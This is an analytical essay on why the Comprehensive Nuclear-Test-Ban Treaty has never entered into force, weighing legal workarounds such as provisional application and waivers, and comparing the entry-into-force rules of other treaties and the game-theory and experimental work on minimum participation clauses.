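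The case has weakened since then. Russia has withdrawn its ratification, and both it and the United States have made their restraint depend on what other states do. Neither government spoke as though a legal rule already forbade testing. An opinion from the International Court of Justice could clarify the law, but Carlson advised against asking for one without some sign that it would be favourable, because a negative finding would be a setback.

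## Is there a way round the missing ratifications?

The treaty's only remedy for a long delay is the conference of ratifying states under Article XIV. Fourteen of these conferences met between 1999 and 2025, and none agreed to bring the treaty into force without the hold-outs. Lawyers and campaigners have proposed several other routes. Some could probably work legally, but those that do not need the major powers' consent would mainly bind the states least likely to test.

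### What the conferences can do

The conferences may agree by consensus on "measures consistent with international law" to "accelerate the ratification process", and in practice they have looked for ways to encourage governments to sign and ratify. Carlson argues that the wording allows more active measures, and thinks a conference could even waive the Annex 2 list if every ratifying state agreed. Johnson (2003), in *Beyond Article XIV*, says the negotiating record clearly shows that the conferences have no such power. Carlson accepts that the negotiators rejected a waiver, but thinks the ratifying states are free to read the article differently today.

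The first conference, in 1999, may have served as a deadline. Five Annex 2 states ratified between 24 September and 5 October that year, according to the dates in the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025). Annex 2 ratifications rose from 18 in May 1999 to 32 by September 2003, but only four more followed, the last in 2012. By then, the states that had not ratified had objections or conditions that a meeting could not resolve.

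The 2003 conference adopted twelve practical measures, including regional seminars and legal help for governments preparing to ratify. Participants could not agree to appoint a special representative or set up a trust fund, so they listed both only as suggestions. They later appointed Jaap Ramaker, who had chaired the treaty negotiations, as special representative. The United States boycotted the conferences of 2001, 2003 and 2005.

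Johnson also describes how the ratifying states gave away one of the few rewards they can offer for ratification, a say over the declaration. In 2003 Israel, which had not ratified and so had no part in the consensus, still kept any direct mention of the NPT out of the text, although South Africa, which had ratified, wanted it in. A state that can block a text without ratifying has one less reason to ratify.

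The fourteenth conference met in New York on 26 September 2025 and adopted its declaration by acclamation, according to the CTBTO. In the draft text, the participants said the prospect for entry into force "remains unclear" and regretted that there had been "no tangible progress" since 2023 towards ratification by the remaining nuclear-weapon states. The declaration urged the nine hold-outs to ratify "without further delay". Two of the nine, Egypt and Israel, joined the ratifying states in the declaration.

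The fifteen measures in the declaration include more seminars, a contact list of volunteer countries and an invitation to the hold-outs to report on their progress. The participants promised to "use all avenues open to us" to encourage ratification. But they looked forward to entry into force "in accordance with Article XIV", which does not support the idea of a waiver.

### The proposed routes

Carlson examined most of the alternatives in his 2019 paper, written when eight ratifications were missing. Several involve provisional application, in which states agree to treat a treaty, or part of it, as legally binding before it enters into force.

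| Route | Who would have to agree | Whom it would bind | Would it allow inspections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty with an easier starting rule | Only the states that join it | Those states | Yes, among them |
| Changing Article XIV by a separate agreement | In practice, all ratifying states | All ratifying states | Yes, among them |
| Waiving the Annex 2 list | All ratifying states | All ratifying states | Yes, among them |
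| Provisional application of the whole treaty | At least most ratifying states, and probably the UN General Assembly | States that take part | Yes, among them |
| Provisional application of Article I alone | Probably the General Assembly, and each state that takes part | States that take part | No |
| Amending the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty | A majority of its parties, including Britain, Russia and the United States | All its parties | Only if the amendment provided for them |
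| Binding Security Council resolution | Nine of the 15 members, with no veto | All UN members | Not from a ban alone |
| Unilateral declarations | Each state for itself | The states that make them | No |

### A second treaty or a new starting rule

Willing states could copy the CTBT into a new treaty with an easier condition for entry into force, but governments might then try to renegotiate other parts of the text. To avoid this, Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, drafted a short "Implementing Agreement" that would incorporate most of the CTBT by reference and add a clause letting each state waive Article XIV for itself, much as Australia had suggested during the negotiations. The treaty could then take effect among the willing states, and others could join over time.

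Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, cites the Law of the Sea Convention as a precedent. In 1994 states changed its rules on deep-sea mining through a separate agreement, after dozens of countries had ratified the Convention but before it took effect. Carlson notes that the effect of such an agreement on the CTBT would be uncertain if some ratifying states stayed out, and that participants might have to repeat their domestic ratification process. Koplow calls the approach cumbersome and would prefer all 44 states to ratify.

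The same precedent might support an agreement that simply replaced Article XIV. The treaty's amendment procedure cannot be used until the treaty enters into force, which Koplow calls a "Catch-22". A separate agreement could avoid that obstacle, but it would change the terms each ratifying state had accepted, so in practice all of them would have to consent.

Another possibility is to amend a treaty that is already in force. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allows a majority of its parties to impose an amendment on the rest, provided that Britain, Russia and the United States are in the majority. In 1988 Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka and Yugoslavia used this rule to propose turning the treaty into a complete ban. Enough parties supported them to force a conference in January 1991, but Britain and the United States opposed the amendment, and their veto ruled out a vote on it. Aaron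 Tovish, who worked on the campaign, argues in UNIDIR's 2006 collection that the effort put pressure on Washington and prepared the way for the CTBT negotiations.

A successful amendment to the 1963 treaty would reach further than the other agreements because it would bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which are parties, even if they voted against it. It would not bind China or North Korea, which are not parties. Johnson dismissed the idea in 2003 because the United States would have to support the amendment.

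### Waiving the list

A waiver would leave the treaty's text unchanged. Carlson argues that Article XIV gives each ratifying state a right to insist on all 44 ratifications, and that states may waive their rights. They could do this through a protocol or a resolution, like the one that set up the Preparatory Commission in 1996. They could also agree on the waiver in advance and activate it only after certain states had ratified.

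All the ratifying states would have to agree to bring the treaty into force without the missing ratifications, because it would bind each of them and the others could not impose it on a state that objected. If they all declared the treaty in force and set up its Conference and Executive Council, Carlson expects that any legal doubts would fade, because "the law will follow the facts".

The legal objection to a waiver is that the negotiators considered one and chose not to include it. Some governments might also need new approval from their parliaments, since the treaty would bind them on terms different from those they had ratified. Politically, any ratifying state could block a waiver, including Britain, which had fought for the strict rule.

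### Provisional application

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows provisional application if the treaty provides for it or if "the negotiating States have in some other manner so agreed". The CTBT does not provide for it, so the negotiating states would have to agree in some other way. Carlson counts as negotiating states all those that took part in the General Assembly's adoption of the text. He therefore thinks another Assembly resolution could authorize provisional application, but an Article XIV conference could only promote the idea.

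Johnson sees fewer obstacles. She argues that the ratifying states can do anything they collectively agree on, as long as it is consistent with the treaty's obligations. In her view, states also agreed to a substantial degree of provisional application when they created the Preparatory Commission. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because an Assembly resolution does not have to be unanimous and Johnson also wanted the Assembly to endorse the agreement.

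*Is it time to consider provisional application of the CTBT?* (Johnson, 2006) sets out a draft arrangement that ratifying states could negotiate at a special conference. Everything in the treaty except Article XIV would apply provisionally. Each ratifying state would take part unless it notified the UN Secretary-General that it did not consent, so most would not need a new decision at home. A state that had only signed could opt in by a similar notification. The arrangement would end when the treaty entered into force, and a state could leave earlier by naming the extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests.

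The opt-in would let a government take part even if its parliament was delaying ratification. An American president could in principle use it without the Senate's approval, but senators would probably object, as Republicans did when Barack Obama turned to the Security Council in 2016.

Applying the whole treaty would create an Executive Council that could order inspections, but not on the territory of a state that stayed out. So inspectors could not have investigated the suspected Chinese test of June 2020 unless China had opted in. Johnson thought in 2006 that the plan would "undoubtedly fail" without Russia or France. Russia had ratified the treaty at that time and would have been included automatically, but it would now have to opt in.

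States could instead apply only Article I, the ban itself. Carlson considered this more practical because it would need no new institutions or budget. He thought supporters could launch it within three to six months, in time for the 2019 conference. The 2025 declaration includes no such step. Almost all the states likely to take part have already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so Carlson wanted Britain, France and Russia to join. He also warned that critics could cite a poor turnout as evidence that states were not committed to the CTBT.

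### Orders and promises

A Security Council resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter could ban India, North Korea and Pakistan from testing without their signatures. After India and Pakistan tested in 1998, the Council "called upon" all states not to test, but lawyers generally treat that phrase as an appeal. A binding ban would need stronger language. Any of the five permanent members could veto it, and critics in the United States would again complain that the government was bypassing the Senate.

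In 2019 Carlson expected Britain, France and Russia to find a ban acceptable because they had ratified the CTBT. He thought the United States was unlikely to support one and that China would probably not act unless the United States did. Russia has since withdrawn its ratification, which makes a ban less likely. Carlson also doubted that the Council had the authority to order states to ratify the treaty.

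A government can bind itself by a unilateral public declaration, without anyone else's consent, if it clearly intends to do so. It cannot then withdraw the promise at will. Whether it can withdraw at all depends on the wording, how far other states have relied on the promise and whether circumstances have changed. Nuclear-armed states could turn their testing moratoria into binding promises at any time, but they have kept the freedom to change them. Declarations made only by states without nuclear weapons would hardly change the legal position.

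In *Nuclear Arms Control by a Pen and a Phone*, Koplow (2015) proposed several steps that a US president could take alone. He conceded that all of them were inferior to a Senate vote and would achieve only part of what entry into force would.

Some smaller steps would leave the treaty's legal status unchanged. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Language Matters* (2011) describes a proposal to stop calling some of the treaty's essential functions "provisional", to make them permanent. Carlson suggested that interested states pay for the data centre in Vienna to operate around the clock. Their national data centres could also jointly examine every seismic event above an agreed level of concern. Such a group could not inspect a site, but it could give governments a shared technical analysis before they started accusing one another.

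### Why the ratifying states have held back

Carlson reported that some states had already indicated disagreement with provisional application. He thought that starting the treaty early by any of these routes would require consensus among the ratifying states, even where the law did not require it. Otherwise some states would follow one set of rules and the rest another, and the CTBT would no longer be a single undertaking.

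Parachini and Birmingham (1999) report in *The CTBT Special Conference on Entry into Force* that Pakistan already opposed provisional application in 1999. After reviewing a Canadian paper on the options for the first conference, they called the idea a "dead end" and expected the American government to struggle to build support for it at home.

Bringing the treaty into force for only some states would leave out states that the monitoring system depends on. In 2019 Carlson counted nine signatories that had not ratified but hosted or were due to host monitoring stations. Three have since ratified and Russia has joined the group, leaving seven: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Nepal, Russia and the United States. The treaty's members would need separate provisional arrangements to keep working with these states and to cover those states' contributions to the budget.

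Supporters particularly feared losing American money. The United States had withheld its contribution to work on on-site inspections since 2002, although it still paid for the monitoring system. In 2001 and 2004, opponents of the treaty in the Bush administration had circulated options that included withdrawing the American signature and suspending funding for the verification system. Some American supporters of the treaty therefore advised against raising provisional application. They thought Republicans had largely forgotten about the treaty and that the proposal would remind them.

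Johnson argued in 2006 that if the United States stopped paying, it would lose valuable data and influence, and more than a hundred states, including Japan and the members of the European Union, could share the shortfall at a modest cost to each. This is less reassuring in 2026, when the Commission's budget is frozen and members are slower to pay. If the United States withdrew, the network could also lose its stations there, which other countries' money could not replace.

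The effect of an early start on the hold-outs is harder to predict. It might encourage them to ratify to gain a vote and posts in the new organization. But it might also ease the pressure on them, because other states could no longer complain that the hold-outs were keeping the treaty from everyone else. Carlson left the question open. Johnson thought in 2003 that American opposition had already relieved India, Pakistan and North Korea of any real pressure, so an early start would do little to reduce it further.

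### A fall-back or an urgent step?

Johnson has been a leading advocate of provisional application, though she considered it premature in 1999 and 2001. By 2003 she wanted states to act before the 2004 American election because she feared that George W. Bush would resume testing if he won a second term. She thought a single further test could destroy the treaty. Three years later she was more cautious and said that governments should consult widely before calling a conference.

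Her fears in 2003 proved too pessimistic. Bush won the election but did not resume testing, and the treaty survived six North Korean tests. But waiting has not brought it into force.

In 2013, Johnson's *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force* presented provisional application as a "fall-back" if the missing states could not ratify in the near term. She thought it could temporarily strengthen the treaty's legal authority but was no substitute for entry into force. She also warned against pursuing the last ratifications "at any cost", because legislators might demand money for nuclear laboratories or other concessions in return. Koplow is more willing to try a workaround, arguing that states must consider "audacious" alternatives if opposition in the United States and elsewhere rules out ratification.

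Provisional application would be more useful if the major nuclear powers joined first. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010) quotes an analyst who thought that American and Chinese ratification could trigger provisional application and make inspections available. Parachini and Birmingham thought it would be realistic if only one or two of the 44 states were missing and all five nuclear-weapon states had ratified. Carlson found general agreement that a single state, such as North Korea, should not be able to block the treaty on its own, but not on what to do about it.

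## How have other treaties set the bar, and what happened?

Negotiators of other treaties also had to decide which states' failure to ratify should delay entry into force. The table lists seven of their rules, from a simple count of ratifications to the consent of every party.

| Treaty | Starting rule | Time from signature to start | Who was outside at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 65 ratifications | 4 years 3 months | Russia, among others |
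| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 50 ratifications | 3 years 4 months | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 others | 1 year 8 months | China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 states, with 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 6 years 11 months | United States, Australia |
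| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 states, with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 6 months | Russia, Iran, Türkiye |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967) | All states concerned, but each state may waive this for itself | 1 year 2 months | All of Latin America except Mexico and El Salvador |
| Adapted Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1999) | All 30 parties | Never started | – |

### A simple number

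The Chemical Weapons Convention's entry-into-force clause is almost the same as the test-ban treaty's. According to the US State Department's *Article XXI Entry into Force*, the convention takes effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than two years after opening for signature. The test-ban treaty's negotiators kept both time limits but required ratification by 44 named states instead of any 65.

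Hungary deposited the 65th ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 31 October 1996, five weeks after the CTBT opened for signature. This set the Convention's entry into force for 29 April 1997. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) reported that the United States and Russia, the only countries that admitted to having chemical weapons, had not yet ratified it.

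American officials could now tell the Senate what the United States would lose by delaying. Nicholas Burns of the State Department said that the country was sure of a seat on the 41-member Executive Council if it ratified promptly, and would otherwise have to accept decisions made without it. John Holum, who ran the government's arms control agency, warned that allies would have to restrict trade in American chemicals, which could mean losing perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Signatories that missed the date could not supply inspectors or staff, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Senate Action on Chemical Treaty Puts Pressure on Russian Duma*. The Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it took effect (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Ratifies CWC*, 1997).

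The deadline did not get Russia to ratify in time. The Duma voted the next day to postpone ratification because of "very difficult economic conditions", according to RFE/RL (1997), and Russia faced the expense of destroying an estimated 40,000 tons of chemical weapons. It ratified that November. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are now outside the Convention.

Trent Lott was still Senate majority leader when the Senate rejected the CTBT two and a half years later, but the two votes differed in more than the treaties' starting rules. A Republican administration had negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, and chemical exporters had money at stake. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, pointed out that an American law from the 1980s already required the country to destroy almost all of its chemical weapons. Approving the convention therefore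 meant giving up much less than senators thought the test ban would require.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons themselves, needed only 50 ratifications and took effect on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the 50th. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* counts 74 parties and 25 further signatories at the end of 2025. They include none of the nine nuclear-armed states or the 33 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. The Monitor argues that each new member adds to the pressure for disarmament, but it also estimates that the number of warheads available for use rose from 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745 in early 2026.

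The Chemical Weapons Convention and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons both reached their thresholds without the states that had the most to give up. The United States then ratified the chemical weapons treaty days before it took effect, and Russia followed some months later. Both governments already supported that treaty, and joining gave them a vote in its organization and spared them its limits on chemical trade with non-members. No nuclear-armed government supports the 2017 treaty, and these governments lose little by staying out.

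### Named powers

The NPT needed ratification by its three depositaries (Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States) and 40 other states. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970 with 46 parties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. China and France, the other two nuclear powers the treaty recognizes, refused to sign. China called the treaty discriminatory, while France promised to behave as if it were a party.

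The NPT's entry-into-force clause named the three nuclear powers that wanted the treaty but not China or France, which rejected it. China joined in March 1992 and France that August. If the negotiators had required all five, the NPT could not have taken effect before August 1992, unless having a veto had led China or France to act differently. Instead, the treaty had 91 parties by 1975 and gained 30 more in the 1980s. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling the six nuclear devices it had secretly built.

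This flexibility had a drawback, since India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and the treaty has never bound them. North Korea joined and later announced its withdrawal. The other parties remained bound despite these absences.

### A share of the problem

A climate treaty can start without a few countries but achieves little without the large emitters. Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol therefore required ratification by at least 55 parties to the UN climate convention, including industrialized countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of all industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

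The clause named no country, but it gave Russia a veto once George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. The United States had produced about 36 per cent of the emissions that counted, and Russia about 17 per cent. The other industrialized countries together accounted for only about 47 per cent, too little for the protocol to take effect without Russia.

The protocol had its 55 states by May 2002, but Russia did not ratify until November 2004. Russia gained from its position before then. At talks in Marrakesh in 2001, the other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. The protocol took effect on 16 February 2005 without the United States.

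The Paris Agreement used the same two figures but counted the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions. China and the United States, which together produced about 38 per cent of those emissions, joined on the same day in September 2016. The agreement met both conditions a month later and took effect on 4 November, little more than six months after it opened for signature. Each country sets its own target, which made the agreement easier to accept than Kyoto, and Barack Obama joined without asking the Senate.

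The United States has since left the Paris Agreement, rejoined it and left again. The agreement stayed in force throughout because its conditions for entry into force applied only once. Under Article XIV of the CTBT, by contrast, a state can undo its ratification while the others are still waiting for the treaty to enter into force.

### Strict conditions that a state may waive

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, has conditions for entry into force at least as demanding as the CTBT's. Under Article 28, reproduced in CIL's *1967 Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, every state in the region must ratify the treaty. All nuclear powers must ratify a protocol promising to respect the zone, and outside powers with territories there must ratify another. The members must also conclude inspection agreements with the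 IAEA.

But paragraph 2 gives each signatory a permanent right to waive any or all of these conditions for itself, when it ratifies or later. The treaty then binds that state towards others that have done the same. Once the treaty was in force for eleven states, they were to set up the agency that oversees it.

The clause settled a dispute much like the one in Geneva in 1996. The drafting commission had proposed a minimum of five parties. According to *Common Security in Latin America*, by Mónica Serrano, Argentina and Brazil insisted that others sign and ratify first. Brazil also demanded guarantees from the nuclear powers before the treaty could bind anyone. Both countries were interested in nuclear technology and did not want limits on it. Chile looked for a compromise. In *La esencia del Tratado de la Proscripción de las Armas Nucleares*, García Robles, the Mexican diplomat who led the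 talks, called entry into force the main problem the negotiators had to solve.

Mexico ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco in September 1967 and El Salvador on 22 April 1968, and both waived all its conditions for entry into force. The treaty took effect between them that day, according to the United Nations' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1968). Brazil had ratified in January without a waiver, so the treaty did not yet bind it. NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty* gives 25 April 1969 as the starting date, probably because enough states had waived the conditions by then to let the treaty's agency begin work.

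By 1987 the treaty had 23 parties. In 1994 Argentina ratified it and Brazil waived the remaining conditions. Cuba's ratification on 23 October 2002 completed the zone. The right of waiver gave Mexico and its neighbours a treaty in force and a working agency for most of the more than 35 years they would otherwise have waited for Cuba.

The first states to waive the treaty's conditions for entry into force gave up little, since neither Mexico nor El Salvador was planning to build a bomb. Argentina and Brazil, which had the most ambitious nuclear programmes, were not bound until they chose to join, after military rule had ended in both countries and they had agreed to inspect each other's facilities. The waiver did not cause those changes, but it meant that a treaty was already in force when they came. Mexico had expected a treaty in force to put moral pressure on Cuba. Britain later argued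 the opposite in Geneva, that a treaty would put more pressure on absent states if it could not enter into force without them. Neither approach has brought the absent states in quickly.

### Every party, with no exceptions

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the following year. In November 1999 the treaty's 30 parties signed an adapted version in Istanbul that replaced the limits for each bloc with limits for each country. It would take effect only when all 30 had ratified it.

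NATO members refused to ratify until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised in Istanbul. Russia ratified in 2004 and denied that ratification was linked to the withdrawals. The only other countries to approve the new version were Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007, citing NATO's failure to ratify the adapted one, and left in 2023. NATO's members then suspended their participation.

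Requiring every party to ratify does not always keep a treaty from taking effect. The original 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had this rule and took effect within two years because all the parties wanted it. They also applied it provisionally for the last few months before then. When the treaty was revised in 1999, NATO governments could use ratification to press Russia on a separate dispute, as Egypt and others do with the test ban.

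An older example involved only five states. In 1922 Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States concluded a treaty on submarines and poison gas in Washington. It never took effect because France refused to ratify it, for reasons unrelated to gas, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war, and several governments declared that it would bind them only towards other parties. Such a reservation protects a state from being bound when its enemies are not, and it gives no state a veto over the treaty's entry into force. This works for a ban on using a weapon, because a state can give up using it against some countries and not others. A nuclear test is not directed at a particular country, so Pakistan could not give up testing towards Canada while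 remaining free to test towards India.

### The trade body that stayed provisional for 47 years

The closest match to the Preparatory Commission comes from trade. After the Second World War, governments were negotiating a charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO), meant to complement the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. In 1947, 23 of them agreed on large tariff cuts in Geneva and did not want to wait for the charter before applying them, so they put the cuts, and the trade rules needed to protect them, into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

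The GATT also had a demanding rule: under Article XXVI, it would take full effect only once governments representing 85 per cent of the listed countries' foreign trade had accepted it. Eight governments, including those of the United States, Britain and France, signed a Protocol of Provisional Application and began applying the agreement on 1 January 1948. Most of the others followed within months.

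Under the protocol, governments had to follow most of the GATT's rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, though this exception didn't cover the rules on tariffs and equal treatment of members. Harry Truman could therefore bring the United States in without a vote in Congress. A government could also leave on 60 days' notice.

The ITO never came into being, although its charter had a fairly lenient starting rule. Fifty-three countries signed the final act of the conference in Havana in March 1948. The charter needed acceptance by a majority of them or, after a year, by only 20. But most governments waited to see what the United States would do, because they saw no point in a trade organization without the largest trading nation. In December 1950 the Truman administration gave up asking Congress for approval. By then, only Liberia had accepted the charter unconditionally.

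The Havana conference had also created an Interim Commission to prepare for the ITO's first meeting. The GATT was legally only an agreement and made no provision for a staff, so the Interim Commission's small secretariat served it. This arrangement outlasted the plan for the ITO by more than four decades. Eric Wyndham White, a British official, ran the secretariat until 1968. In 1955 governments drew up a charter for a more modest permanent body, the Organization for Trade Cooperation, but Congress did not approve that either.

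The provisional system still grew from 23 members to 128 by the end of 1994, and its members completed eight rounds of trade negotiations. It also had lasting weaknesses. Members kept old laws that broke the rules, and a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling because adopting it required consensus.

Governments never met the 85 per cent condition. They finally replaced the arrangement with a new treaty, signed in Marrakesh in April 1994, which created the WTO. They wanted things the provisional system could not easily provide, such as binding rulings on disputes and rules for services and patents. The treaty left its starting date to a meeting of ministers, who chose 1 January 1995. The United States joined with the approval of Congress. Members then left the old GATT, which ended a year later, but its rules carried on within the new treaty.

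Like the GATT's secretariat, the Preparatory Commission has an interim mandate with no end date and serves members who have learned to work with it. But provisional application made the GATT's main rules binding on its members, whereas the CTBT's signatories have never provisionally applied the test ban in Article I. Tariff cuts also reward the countries that make them, because a government can refuse them to countries outside the agreement, while a state that stops testing cannot withhold the benefit from states that have not ratified.

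### Why a strict rule can help

Economists call rules of this kind minimum participation clauses. Their main use is to stop states from enjoying a treaty's benefits without joining it. Suppose ten identical states could each restrain themselves, for instance by cutting pollution. Restraint costs a state 6 and gives each of the ten states, including itself, a benefit of 1.

| States that restrain themselves | Result for each of them | Result for each of the others |
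|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | – |

If all ten restrain themselves, each gains 4. But any one of them can do better by dropping out, because it saves 6 and loses only 1. The same is true however many others take part, so without a clause all ten drop out and each ends with 0.

Now suppose the treaty starts only if seven states join. If exactly seven have joined and one leaves, the treaty lapses and the state that left gets 0 instead of 1, so none of the seven wants to leave. The other three have no reason to join, because an eighth member would get 2, while an outsider gets 7.

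A clause that requires all ten states to join works even better. The treaty cannot start without every one of them, so each gains 4 if all join, and none benefits from staying out. A waiver would undermine this, because a state that expected the other nine to start without it could stay out and get 9. Britain's case for a strict CTBT rule follows the same logic, and it holds as long as every required state prefers the treaty to no treaty.

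An eleventh state that faces a cost of 12 would prefer no treaty, because even if all eleven restrained themselves, it would receive 11 and end with −1. If the clause requires its ratification, it refuses, and the treaty cannot take effect however many others ratify. The ten willing states then get 0 each instead of the 4 each they could have had without the eleventh.

The ten could pay the eleventh to join. If it joined, they would gain 5 each, or 50 in total, and it would need only a little more than 1 to come out ahead. But a state that knows it is indispensable can ask for far more than it would lose by joining, as Russia's experience with Kyoto suggests. Payment also helps less when the state wants something the others cannot give, such as a rival's disarmament.

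### Models and experiments

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, by Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice (2009), models countries that choose the clause themselves, unlike those in the example. The countries first agree on the minimum number of members, then decide whether to join, and finally set their policies. They accept a binding minimum, even though some of them intend to stay out, because outsiders also gain when the clause holds the members together. The resulting treaty includes only some of the countries. The model assumes that countries know one another's interests, which negotiators often do not. Misjudging those interests does more harm under a strict rule, since a single mistake about a required state can stop the treaty.

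Researchers can use laboratory experiments to test whether people behave as such models predict. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Robyn Dawes and colleagues (1986) gave each member of a seven-person group $5 to keep or contribute. If enough members contributed (three in some groups, five in others), everyone received $10, including those who had kept their money. Otherwise the contributors lost their $5. About half contributed.

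The researchers then removed the two reasons for holding back, one at a time. In one version, contributors got their money back if the group fell short, much as a state escapes a treaty's duties if too few others ratify. About six in ten contributed, only slightly more than before. In the other version, there was no refund, but if the group succeeded, those who had kept their money had to pay as well. Nearly nine in ten contributed. Participants seemed to care less about losing their own contribution than about the chance to profit from other people's. A participation clause protects states from being bound when too few others join, but since no authority can collect from states that stay out, it prevents them from benefiting without joining only if it requires every state to ratify.

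Talking beforehand helped a great deal in an earlier experiment with similar seven-person groups. Alphons van de Kragt, John Orbell and Dawes (1983) found that every group allowed to discuss the problem reached its target, usually by choosing exactly as many members as it needed. Each of those members then knew the outcome depended on them.

Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people would accept an agreement that let others avoid contributing. Participants in groups of four could join an organization that would make its members contribute fully to a common fund. The organization started only if everyone who had joined voted for it. Depending on how much the fund paid, two or three members were enough to gain from starting without the rest. But most organizations that started included all four people, and participants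 often voted down smaller ones that would have left them better off. In the ten-state example, this would mean seven states refusing a gain of 1 because three outsiders would get 7.

The finding helps explain why negotiators might insist on full participation even when a smaller treaty would benefit them. It is less useful for understanding cases where one member does not want the treaty at all, because the four participants had the same interests and could try again in the next round within minutes.

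Enforcement makes a high threshold harder to reach. David McEvoy and colleagues (2011), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, compared groups whose members automatically kept their promises with groups whose members could cheat and had to pay for an enforcer. The extra cost raised the number of members needed for membership to be profitable. In theory, this should have produced larger coalitions and a bigger common fund. In the laboratory, the fund was smaller, partly because groups had trouble reaching the higher number and partly because some members cheated.

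## Did the rule cause the permanent provisional state?

In 2019 Carlson blamed the treaty's delay mainly on the key states that had not ratified, and called the "exceptionally difficult" entry-into-force rule another major factor. The Preparatory Commission may also work well enough to make ratification seem less urgent.

Ratification dates help to separate these explanations. If the treaty had needed any 65 ratifications, it would have taken effect in March 2001 and the Commission would have handed over to the permanent organization, but the ban would still not have bound the United States or China. So the rule explains why the organization is still provisional, but the ban does not bind the major powers because they are unwilling to ratify it. The Commission's success probably matters least, though it makes staying out more comfortable.

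### Replaying the ratifications

The table applies other entry-into-force rules to the dates states deposited their ratifications. It keeps Article XIV's 180-day wait and two-year minimum, and counts Russia from 30 June 2000, when it ratified. It also assumes that every government would have acted on the same date under any rule, which is doubtful for some.

| Starting rule | When states would have met it | Start of the treaty |
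|---|---|---|
| Each ratifying state may waive the list for itself | March 1998, if the first 11 states had all waived | 24 September 1998 |
| Any 30 ratifications (Japan's proposal) | 19 March 1999 | 15 September 1999 |
| Any 65 ratifications (the chemical weapons rule) | 20 September 2000 | 19 March 2001 |
| Ramaker's compromise: 75 ratifications after five years | September 2001, with 81 | Late 2001 or 2002, unless a conference failed to approve it |
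| Any 36 of the 44 Annex 2 states | 6 February 2012 | 4 August 2012 |
| 95 per cent of the Annex 2 states, or 42 | Never; the peak was 36 | – |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | Never; the peak was three | – |
| The American waiver of 1996 | Never; all five nuclear-weapon states had to ratify before a conference could meet | – |
| All 44 Annex 2 states (Article XIV) | Never; the peak was 36 | – |

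Any rule that required both the United States and China to ratify would have failed, however lenient it was about other countries. Carlson writes that without the American waiver, the Annex 2 list has mainly delayed the treaty. But the waiver would not have shortened the delay.

Australia's version of the waiver had no such condition, but it allowed only one conference, two years after signature. In September 1998, 21 states had ratified, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Those 21 states would have had to decide, four months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, whether to bring a worldwide treaty into force among themselves.

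Another possible model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose entry-into-force rule named only the nuclear powers that wanted the treaty. A test-ban treaty that required ratification by only Britain, France, Russia and 40 other states would have taken effect on 27 December 2000. But negotiators in 1996 would not have chosen that list, because the United States was the main force behind the treaty and they had no reason to leave it out.

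### Would governments have ratified on the same dates?

If the treaty had needed only 65 ratifications to enter into force, the three nuclear-weapon states that ratified it are the ones most likely to have behaved differently. Ratifying carried little risk for them under Article XIV, because the treaty could not take effect without the United States and China. Russia ratified eight months after the US Senate rejected the treaty. Under a 65-ratification rule, Russia would have accepted a ban that did not apply to either country, and it might have waited.

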